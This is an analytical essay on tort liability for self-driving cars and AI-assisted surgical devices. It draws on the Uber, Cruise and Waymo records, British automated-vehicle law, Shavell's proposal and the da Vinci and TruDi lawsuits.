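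The SUV came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. A lawyer could have cited Volvo's system, which was already installed in the car, as a reasonable alternative design.

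Uber was relying on Vasquez to brake. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

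Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. Her lawyer told the judge that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car. Uber could not pass the civil loss on to Vasquez, but she alone faced criminal punishment for a crash that Uber's design decisions had made more likely.

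The day after the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere. It resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then it had:

- changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on
- removed the one-second delay
- made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed
- taught the software that pedestrians may cross anywhere
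- put a second person back in each car and added a camera to check the driver's attention.

When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and missed Herzberg. Removing the delay caused no increase in false alarms at the new low speed.

These changes followed an internal assessment, an external review and meetings with NTSB investigators. Arizona's governor had also suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash. The settlement had already fixed what Uber owed for Herzberg's death, so liability could have influenced the new design only through fear of future claims. The NTSB's account doesn't show how much that fear mattered compared with Uber's wish to resume road testing.

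### Cruise's pullover in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then drove towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision and to stay still after others. In this case, the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The car began to move about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before Cruise's remote staff could intervene. A camera on its left side showed the woman's lower legs throughout. The car stopped again only because a wheel was slipping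 against her body, which triggered a fault mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but Cruise's designers had not prepared the software for a case in which pulling over was dangerous. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged the designers to make the cars move quickly.

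Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 2 November and issued an update that would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The injured woman settled for between $8 million and $12 million, according to an unnamed source whose account Fortune (2024) says it verified. If Cruise paid that much each time the fault recurred, each mile driven would cost it between 8 cents and $1.20 more. Even 8 cents a mile would come to $8 million over 100 million miles, which should easily justify a software update.

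Cruise could have blamed the Nissan driver and the pedestrian for part of the harm. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and other non-economic losses. But neither the driver nor the pedestrian had made the car drive off again, and the settlement doesn't show how the parties divided the blame.

#### What Cruise paid for saying too little

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had planned to show regulators the full video without explaining it. Internet problems disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA.

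California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited an unreasonable risk to public safety and accused Cruise of not disclosing the pullover maneuver. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country.

| Consequence | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8m–$12m | Her injuries |
| NHTSA penalty | $1.5m | Incomplete crash reports |
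| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |
| California Public Utilities Commission penalty | $112,500 | Allegations of a cover-up |
| Suspension of California driverless permits | No driverless service in the state | Safety risk and incomplete disclosure |

*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024) covers the NHTSA penalty, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* covers the state penalty. The criminal fine came with a three-year agreement, described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise does not run a compliance programme and report on it every year. All three financial penalties were for what Cruise told officials, not for how its car behaved.

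The permits are hard to value, but GM had planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025, and the settlement equals three or four days of that. After the suspension, Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, as reported in KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition. Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, mostly before the crash, so GM might have closed it anyway. But losing the permits shut down Cruise's service in its home city within a day, which a settlement of this size could not have done.

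The state's permit suspension probably did more than the injury claim to get the fleet off the road. Cruise finished its three-week review of the fault on 23 October, while its cars were still carrying passengers. It paused the whole fleet only after the suspension, which it listed among its reasons.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension self-inflicted, caused by the way Cruise had dealt with regulators. That gives other developers good reason to report crashes fully. Tort liability can discourage them from doing so, since a candid crash report also gives the injured person evidence.

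### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also runs its own cars. In September 2026, it published results for 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. It calculated that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes and human drivers would have been in about 1,025.

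Insurance claims are closer to what a company has to pay. The reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25 million of Waymo's miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Insurers can observe these claims directly, so insurance need not weaken Waymo's incentive to drive safely if its premiums follow its claims.

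The comparison with human drivers has limits. Waymo uses the average crash rate in the areas where it operates, which includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that a new car with modern safety equipment may compare well with an older human-driven fleet regardless of its software. They put the US average at one death for every 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so its record is much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

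Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. The company recalled its software in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck, and in May 2025, over collisions with gates and chains. It recalled the software again in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A Waymo car later struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB is investigating, and NHTSA opened its own inquiry on 28 January 2026.

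Injured people have sued Waymo too. Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, filed a claim in June 2025, alleging that a passenger opened the door of a Waymo stopped in a San Francisco bike lane and knocked her into a second Waymo. Her case shows that a robotaxi company can still share the blame with someone else, such as a passenger.

A high q may encourage care, but it doesn't guarantee it. Like Waymo, Uber and Cruise had almost nobody to pass their losses to, yet they put badly prepared software on public roads. Waymo's record is what one would expect from a company that pays for most of the harm it causes, but nobody can say how much of its safety is due to liability. Its managers also watched Cruise lose its permits, and there is no similar company with a low q to compare Waymo with.

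### A careful driver or a safe fleet

When no human is driving, courts have to decide what to compare the software with. *Nilsson v. General Motors*, filed in a California federal court in January 2018, was an early attempt to treat the car as the driver. Oscar Nilsson collided with a Cruise test car while riding his motorcycle in San Francisco. He alleged that the car began to change lanes, then veered back into him as he passed.

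Nilsson made a single claim of negligence, arguing that the car had driven carelessly. Alleging a design defect would have required evidence about the software. GM accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied that it had failed to, citing a police report that blamed Nilsson. The two sides settled later that year, so no court ruled on whether a car can be negligent.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose putting Nilsson's approach into law by creating a legal category called the "computer driver". Under the test in their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a computer driver is negligent if it takes less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have taken in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would then pay, however thorough its testing was, and the claimant wouldn't have to find the fault in the software or propose a better design.

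Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed a different approach in 2017. He pointed out that one operating system drives every car in a fleet, so the fleet's overall performance is good evidence of whether the design is reasonably safe. A manufacturer that had tested the system adequately and warned of the remaining risk would generally not be liable when a properly working car crashed. This would make liability easier to predict and insure.

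A fleet can do well on Geistfeld's measure and still fail Widen and Koopman's. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a given distance, a robotaxi fleet has 20, and each crash costs $1 million. An attentive human would have avoided eight of the fleet's crashes, for example by waiting behind a stopped school bus, but no human could have reacted fast enough to avoid the other 12.

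The fleet is 80% safer than human drivers. If courts look only at that record, the company pays nothing. If they compare each crash with what an attentive human would have done, it pays $8 million. The company is now considering two improvements, each of which costs $3 million and prevents six of the crashes:

| Improvement | Harm prevented | Liability saved under the human-driver standard | Liability saved under the fleet standard |
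|---|---|---|---|
| Training on stopped school buses | $6m | $6m | $0 |
| Braking faster than any human can | $6m | $0 | $0 |

Only the human-driver standard gives the company a reason to buy the school-bus training. Neither standard gives it a reason to buy the faster braking, because the company never had to pay for crashes a human couldn't avoid under the human-driver standard, and it had already passed the fleet standard. A company whose fleet was just short of the pass mark would instead buy whichever improvement was cheaper, because passing would remove its liability for all the remaining crashes.

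A court could also ask whether this gap in the design was reasonable, instead of relying on the overall record. Extra training that costs $3 million and prevents $6 million of harm looks like a reasonable alternative design, but the claimant might have to prove that it would have worked.

Making a fleet pay for eight crashes when it prevents 80 is less unfair than it may seem, because human drivers are liable for their negligence too. If carelessness caused 60 of their 100 crashes, they and their insurers would owe $60 million, so the safer fleet still has a large advantage. But one company pays the whole $8 million, while thousands of motorists share the $60 million.

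The two standards also favour different kinds of testing. Under the human-driver standard, a developer should search for situations, however rare, that people handle better than its software, and train on those. Under the fleet standard, it should concentrate on the most common crashes and collect enough miles to prove its average crash rate. It could also lower that rate by driving more on easy roads, unless the court adjusted for road difficulty.

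Averages can hide serious faults. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Uber's record before the Tempe crash also gave little hint that its software could not cope with a woman walking across the road. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the Uber.

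After the dragging, Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet running partly by citing its overall safety record. Cruise's own technical consultants conceded that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Under Widen and Koopman's test, Cruise would almost certainly have been liable for the dragging.

The first impact is harder to judge. The consultants say that the car could have avoided the woman by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, but that a reasonable human could not have reacted that fast. Koopman replies that at least some drivers would already have slowed down or swerved after seeing the Nissan hit her. If a jury sided with the consultants, Cruise would owe nothing for an impact that its car could have avoided.

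## Britain's insurer-pays-first rule and carmakers' promises to pay

Waymo and Cruise owned the cars that crashed, so the claims came straight to them. If a family owns the self-driving car instead, British law makes the family's insurer pay the victim first and lets it try to recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards. The developer's share of the loss, q, therefore depends largely on how often insurers recover the money.

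### What the insurer has to pay

Parliament passed the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* before any self-driving car was on sale. Its liability rules took effect in Great Britain on 21 April 2021, according to Goudkamp, a legal scholar. Traditional motor insurance covers damage that a driver causes through fault, as Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains. If the car was driving itself, there may be no driver fault for the policy to cover, and the victim might have to sue a manufacturer.

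The Act covers cars that the government lists as able to drive themselves safely in at least some situations. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. This excludes supervised systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

If a listed car causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most property damage, but not for damage to the car. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The person in the driving seat can claim too, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that wasn't appropriate. The insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame.

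The policy may exclude an insured person's own losses if the accident resulted directly from software alterations that the policy prohibits and that the person made or knew about. It may also exclude them if the person failed to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical. In both cases the insurer still pays an injured stranger, but it may then reclaim the money from the insured person, as far as the policy allows.

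This gives owners a good reason to install updates, but it could also leave an owner paying for a crash that began with the developer's faulty software. Under the Act, an update is safety-critical only if using the car without it would be unsafe, so a developer that issues one comes close to admitting that the previous version was unsafe. A developer could avoid a dispute over who should pay by stopping the car from driving itself until the owner installs the update.

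### What the 2024 Act adds

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the government list with a system of authorisation. Each authorised model must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. This company may be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must show that it has the money and competence for the role. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, so a company that failed to disclose that its car had dragged someone, as Cruise did, would risk prosecution in Britain.

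The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge them with an offence such as dangerous driving for the way the car drives itself. This immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. The user-in-charge remains responsible for duties such as insuring the car.

Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That standard is higher than the average human record Waymo uses for comparison. The draft principles include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The standard governs whether a car may be on the road, but doesn't directly decide who pays after a crash. A court could still use it to decide whether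 a car was defective, but would then have to choose whether to apply it to the single crash or to the fleet's whole record.

Under the 2024 Act, the authorised company answers to the regulator, but it doesn't automatically owe the insurer anything after a crash. The Act therefore changes less for an insurer that wants its money back than an industry view quoted in Insurance Times suggests. According to that view, making the manufacturer responsible should make insurance "more straightforward".

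Much of the 2024 Act still needs detailed regulations. The part that allows permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes regulations the government laid in July on the words companies may use to market automated vehicles. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. Until then there will be little evidence of how British insurers and manufacturers divide these losses in practice.

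### One claim, from the cyclist to the manufacturer

Suppose an authorised car, driving itself into low sun, turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her back. Her losses come to £400,000. A court would put 10% of the blame on her because she had no lights on, so the car's insurer pays her £360,000. She has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but she doesn't have to prove anything about its software.

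The insurer then tries to recover its payout from the manufacturer. Under section 5 of the 2018 Act, anyone else who is liable to the victim is "under the same liability to the insurer". The insurer therefore has to prove, as the cyclist would have had to, that the manufacturer was negligent or that the car was defective under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That Act is Britain's strict product liability statute, and it applies a consumer-expectations test.

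Recovery could fail for several reasons. The manufacturer holds the records of what the car detected and why it turned, and Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* notes that the 2018 Act does not address capturing and sharing this data. Germany requires a "black box" that records whether the human or the system was in control, but this would settle only who was driving. The manufacturer might also argue that one bad turn does not make a car defective if the fleet is safer than careful drivers, or that the fault came from software the owner downloaded, which may not count as a product under a statute written for physical goods.

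An insurer also has to decide whether suing is worth the money. Suppose it has a 40% chance of proving a defect, each side would spend £100,000 on lawyers and experts, and the loser pays both sides' costs. On average, suing over the cyclist's £360,000 claim would gain the insurer £24,000, while suing over a £200,000 claim would lose it £40,000. With these numbers, claims below £300,000 aren't worth pursuing individually, so the developer pays nothing for them.

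An insurer has an advantage over a single victim because it may see the same fault many times. Suing separately over fifty claims of £20,000 each would not be worthwhile, but a single lawsuit would be well worth bringing if it could settle them all for the legal costs of one.

A developer can bear some of the loss from crashes without being sued. If a car model causes one £360,000 claim a year for every 5,000 cars, the insurer has to charge each owner £72 a year to cover it. A software improvement that halved those crashes would save each owner £36 a year, or £3.6 million across 100,000 cars. The developer could charge more for the safer car, but only if insurers price each model (and preferably each software version) separately and buyers compare premiums before choosing. If an insurer spreads the cost of claims over all its customers, the developer has less incentive to make the car safer.

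### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the 1987 statute. It published its provisional proposals on 8 October 2026, and its consultation runs until 14 January 2027. Several of them, listed on the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, address the points where the cyclist's insurer could fail:

- Software and AI systems would count as products, even if the supplier delivered them by download.
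- Courts would have a clearer framework for deciding what is defective.
- In cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, a court could presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproved it. The proposals also include a "risk-sharing mechanism" for such cases.

The European Union has already made similar changes in its new Product Liability Directive. Because the insurer takes over the cyclist's claim, it should benefit from a presumption that helps her. The same assumptions about legal costs show how much this could matter:

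| Size of claim | Average result of suing with a 40% chance of winning | Average result with a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | −£100,000 | −£25,000 |
| £200,000 | −£40,000 | +£80,000 |
| £360,000 | +£24,000 | +£192,000 |

A presumption that raised the insurer's chances to 70% would make claims above about £86,000 worth pursuing. But a court would apply it only in exceptional cases. The Commission would also keep the existing defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, and update them for digital products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on it. Automated cars could therefore go on sale in Britain before the law on recovering losses from their makers changes.

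The review is also meant to help insurers. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) argues that a suitable regime would let them price the risks of new technologies adequately. That could strengthen the incentives from both premiums and lawsuits.

### Carmakers that offered to pay

A manufacturer can raise its own q by promising to pay. In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Over the next decade Volvo sold no car that could drive without supervision, so the promise cost it very little.

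Mercedes-Benz did sell such a system, Drive Pilot, which let the driver look away from the road in heavy motorway traffic. From 2022, buyers in Germany could order it on two of the company's most expensive models. News reports said Mercedes had accepted legal responsibility for crashes while the system was driving, but the promise applied only if the driver used the system properly and took over when asked. German law makes the car's owner, and so the owner's insurer, liable for most crashes without proof of fault. In an ordinary case the insurer would pay the victim and then face much the same problem as the cyclist's insurer in Britain.

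Drive Pilot worked only on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h, and not through roadworks or in bad weather. These limits made an expensive crash much less likely, but Mercedes did not choose all of them to reduce what it might have to pay, since international rules originally capped such systems at 60 km/h. Regulators raised the cap to 130 km/h from 2023, but Mercedes went only to 95 km/h, in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. Mercedes had more freedom in setting this lower limit, though it may have reflected what the sensors could do rather than fear of liability. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build.

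The Chinese carmaker BYD made a smaller promise that was easier to use. In July 2025 it said it would cover losses from automated parking in cars with its "God's Eye" driver-assistance system. Owners could go to BYD's service department instead of their insurer, so a claim would not raise their premiums. The promise applied only to parking in China, not to the same cars' driver assistance on the road, where a crash could kill someone.

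BYD's promise gives it the stronger incentive per pound of damage, because BYD pays without anyone having to prove a defect. But a parking car moves at walking pace and usually damages only property. Mercedes's promise covered a system that could injure people, but left more of the loss with insurers. Both companies were also advertising their confidence in their software, and neither has shown that its promise led it to train or test that software differently.

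### Should the money go to the state?

Even a manufacturer that paid every claim without argument might not spend enough on safety. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2020) argues that once most cars drive themselves, strict manufacturer liability would tend to leave accident risks the same as with no liability. This is surprising because his best-known work favours strict liability. He argued in 1980 that it was better than negligence because it also influences how much people engage in a risky activity, as Wagner recounts in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*.

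The difficulty arises when two automated cars from different makers collide. Suppose the makers are A and B, and the people in each car suffer £100,000 of harm. Either maker could have prevented the crash and so avoided the full £200,000 of harm. The table shows how much of this loss A and its customers bear. The customers' uncompensated losses matter to A because people will pay less for a car likely to leave them with such losses.

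| Rule | Harm to A's own customers | Payment for harm in B's car | Total on A's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | £100,000 | £0 | £100,000 |
| Each maker compensates the people in the other car | £0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Each maker pays the state, and nobody receives damages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |

If preventing the crash would cost A £150,000, A would pay for it under the third rule but not under the first two. Making each company compensate its own customers wouldn't help, because the two makers would still be dividing £200,000 between them. Both makers can face the full £200,000 only if someone collects more than the victims receive. Shavell therefore proposes a form of strict liability in which the damages go to the state, and argues that it would be easy to administer.

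Under the proposal, injured people would get nothing from the maker and would need their own insurance or public support. British motor insurance law, by contrast, has historically focused on compensating victims quickly and fairly, according to the explanatory notes to the 2018 Act. Both sides would also have a reason to hide a collision, since reporting it would bring a bill and no compensation. Automated cars keep detailed records, but the companies that would owe the money may hold them.

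The payment could also be too large. If A made both cars, ordinary strict liability would already make it bear the whole £200,000. If A also had to pay £200,000 to the state while its customers went uncompensated, the total on A's side would be £400,000, and A would have reason to spend up to twice the cost of the crash on preventing it. The rule would need an exception for such collisions, which would be common if a few companies supplied most of the cars.

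A court that can tell good software from bad could solve the problem without sending money to the state. If it found A's software defective but not B's, A would have to pay for the harm in both cars. Epstein (2019), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, defends traditional liability rules of this general kind on the grounds that they help innovation. Shavell thinks no conventional rule would control the risk well. The disagreement depends heavily on whether courts can judge a driving system accurately, and it can be difficult even to bring them the evidence, as the example of the cyclist's insurer shows.

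Shavell's problem also requires two makers that could each have prevented the crash. When an automated car hits a pedestrian, only one maker is involved, so ordinary strict liability can put the whole loss on that maker.

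## Surgical robots and AI navigation: the da Vinci and TruDi lawsuits

A surgical patient, like a pedestrian hit by an automated car, usually knows nothing about the machine's design and never sees its manual. But the patient's surgeon decides whether and how to use the machine, and American law lets its maker rely heavily on the surgeon.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a drug or medical device can satisfy its duty to warn the patient by warning the doctor. The doctor knows both the product and the patient, and the patient relies on the doctor's judgement. A maker that has properly described the risks may therefore assume that the doctor will take them into account. Yeary (2017) calls this "drug and device products liability law 101" on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies.

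The rule covers only warnings, so a patient can still claim that the design was defective. But comment k to section 402A can also make that claim harder. It exempts "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as the early rabies vaccine, from strict liability if the maker prepared them properly and gave a proper warning. If a court treats a surgical device as unavoidably unsafe, a proper warning to the surgeon also protects the maker against strict liability for the design.

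Suppose a surgical robot injures obese patients more often than others because its arms have too little room to move. Redesigning the arms could take years, but the maker could add an instruction to the manual in an afternoon, advising surgeons to choose thinner patients. If a surgeon ignores it, the surgeon's malpractice insurer will probably pay much of the loss, so the maker has reduced q, its own share, at almost no cost.

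The warning may also prevent injuries, since surgeons are more likely to follow a manual than drivers are to read one. Training prevents more injuries, but the maker spends money on it and loses sales, because a hospital is less likely to buy a robot that takes its surgeons a year to learn.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci, a robot that holds surgical instruments inside the patient while a surgeon controls them remotely. The lawsuit over Fred Taylor's operation therefore involved no learned policy. It concerned how far a maker can rely on the surgeon, a question that will also matter for more autonomous machines.

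According to Justice Owens's majority opinion for the Washington Supreme Court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017), Intuitive required surgeons to perform two supervised operations before using its da Vinci robot alone, and left any further requirements to hospitals. Harrison Medical Center, which had bought a da Vinci, required only those two. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations.

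Intuitive gave surgeons three relevant warnings about removing the prostate:

- Choose patients with a body mass index below 30.
- Avoid patients who have already had lower abdominal surgery.
- Tilt the patient steeply, head down, during the operation.

On 9 September 2008, Scott Bildsten performed his first unsupervised prostate removal with the robot. He had previously done 80 to 100 by open surgery. His patient, Taylor, had a body mass index of 39 and had already had three lower abdominal operations. Bildsten did not tilt him steeply because of his weight.

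During the operation, Taylor suffered a tear in his rectal wall, and the surgeons had to switch to open surgery. He later had respiratory and kidney failure, became incontinent and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years after the operation, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued his doctors, the hospital and Intuitive, but the doctors and the hospital settled before trial. The trial judge dismissed every claim against Intuitive except failure to warn, so the jury did not consider whether a different robot would have been safer. In 2013 the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. An expert called by Intuitive had testified that Bildsten was negligent.

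The Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict on 9 February 2017 because the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The state's product liability statute requires makers to provide warnings "with the product", and the hospital was the buyer. The learned-intermediary rule did not help Intuitive, since a surgeon passes warnings to patients but has no duty to pass them to the hospital. Justice Owens compared the robot to an airliner, whose maker gives a manual to the airline as well as to the pilots. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use the robot, so they need to know its risks to set sensible requirements.

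The court also held that strict liability applies to claims of inadequate warnings for such devices. A maker can use the comment k exemption only after showing that its warnings were adequate, so it cannot avoid strict liability for an inadequate warning by arguing that surgery is dangerous.

The ruling increased Intuitive's expected liability in Washington, but Intuitive could reduce it by sending hospitals the same manual. Doing so might protect some patients, because a hospital that knew about the weight limit could stop less experienced surgeons from operating on patients like Taylor. The ruling did not require Intuitive to train anyone for longer. Taylor's side had argued at trial that the company had a duty to train surgeons, but did not pursue the point in the Supreme Court.

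The court ordered a new trial, which Intuitive could still win. It could argue that Bildsten's decision to ignore specific warnings was a superseding cause, one that breaks the link between the maker's failure and the injury. Josette Taylor, who had continued her husband's case, would have to show that warning the hospital would have made a difference when warning the surgeon had not. Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning, but dissented because she thought only the hospital could sue over it.

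Defence lawyers criticized the decision. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, calls it an unwarranted expansion of the duty, and Yeary argues that no precedent supported it. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the ruling may apply to any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries. A company that sold lifting robots to a nursing home might then have to warn the home's managers as well as the nurses who operate the robots.

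### The other da Vinci claims

Many other patients brought claims over the da Vinci. In April 2014 Intuitive told investors that it had set aside about $67 million, roughly 3% of its 2013 revenue, to settle product liability claims. Lawyers for patients, including Taylor's, alleged that the company trained surgeons too little and that its sales staff encouraged hospitals to keep their requirements low.

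A large group of claims concerned scissors that use electric current to cut and seal tissue. Patients alleged that current had escaped through a protective cover and burned them. Intuitive first gave more instructions, writing to hospitals in 2011 about how to use the covers correctly. It changed the hardware later, withdrawing one version of the cover in 2012 and recalling some of the scissors in 2013. Injury reports and legal claims were arriving over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to liability.

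### TruDi and the reports to the FDA

TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. The new feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The surgeon still moves the instruments but relies on the display to locate things that are hard to see.

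This makes it harder to justify relying on the surgeon. Bildsten could weigh his patient and check the manual, but a surgeon whose screen shows an instrument a few millimetres from its true position may have no way of noticing. A general warning that the display can be wrong helps little unless the maker also explains when errors are likely and how to check for them.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compared the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after AI was added to TruDi. In about three years without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In roughly four years with AI, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured, most of them allegedly after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong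 location for their instruments. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

The number of reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the AI did not necessarily cause the increase. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would have barely changed. Publicity about AI might also have led more people to report problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of the same incident. Many reports lack the detail needed to tell a software error from a surgical one. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

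An investigation may confirm far fewer device failures than were reported. At least 16 reports alleged that another AI device, Medtronic's heart monitor, had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, though the company was reviewing its own product.

To find out whether the AI made TruDi more dangerous, someone would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with each software version and how far the instrument's displayed position was from its true position. Acclarent or its suppliers are most likely to have those figures.

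#### The 2023 recall

TruDi had at least one confirmed software fault. On 21 September 2023 Acclarent told customers that the system could display the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units running version 2.3.1 of the software and lists the cause as "Software Design Change". The possible consequences included fluid leaks, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent asked hospitals to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2.

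The recall notice does not mention AI. An ordinary programming mistake could produce the same error, so the recall should not count as evidence against the machine learning. The recall also does not closely match the two TruDi lawsuits, which concern balloons that surgeons inflated in the sinuses. But it shows that a software update can introduce a dangerous navigation error and that a later update can correct it.

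### The Ralph and Fernihough lawsuits

Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023. Both allege that TruDi misled their surgeon, Marc Dean, and that damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, caused each of them to have a stroke. Surgeons removed part of Ralph's skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later she still had trouble walking without a brace.

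Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas court to make Acclarent testify and hand over documents about the AI, so that she could find out whether she had a case. Her lawyer explained that product liability suits are expensive and that she feared preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state claims. He wanted to know whether Acclarent's engineers had redesigned the software or another company had supplied the AI, and who had checked that its output about patients' anatomy was not guesswork.

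The trial judge granted the request, but an appeals court overruled the decision on 7 June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's deadline for suing. Justice Walker (2024) held in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Ralph had not shown why she needed the evidence before suing. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement identifying the AI supplier, and Ralph already had evidence from Dean and from the company that monitored her nerves during surgery. The court ordered her to pay the costs of the proceeding.

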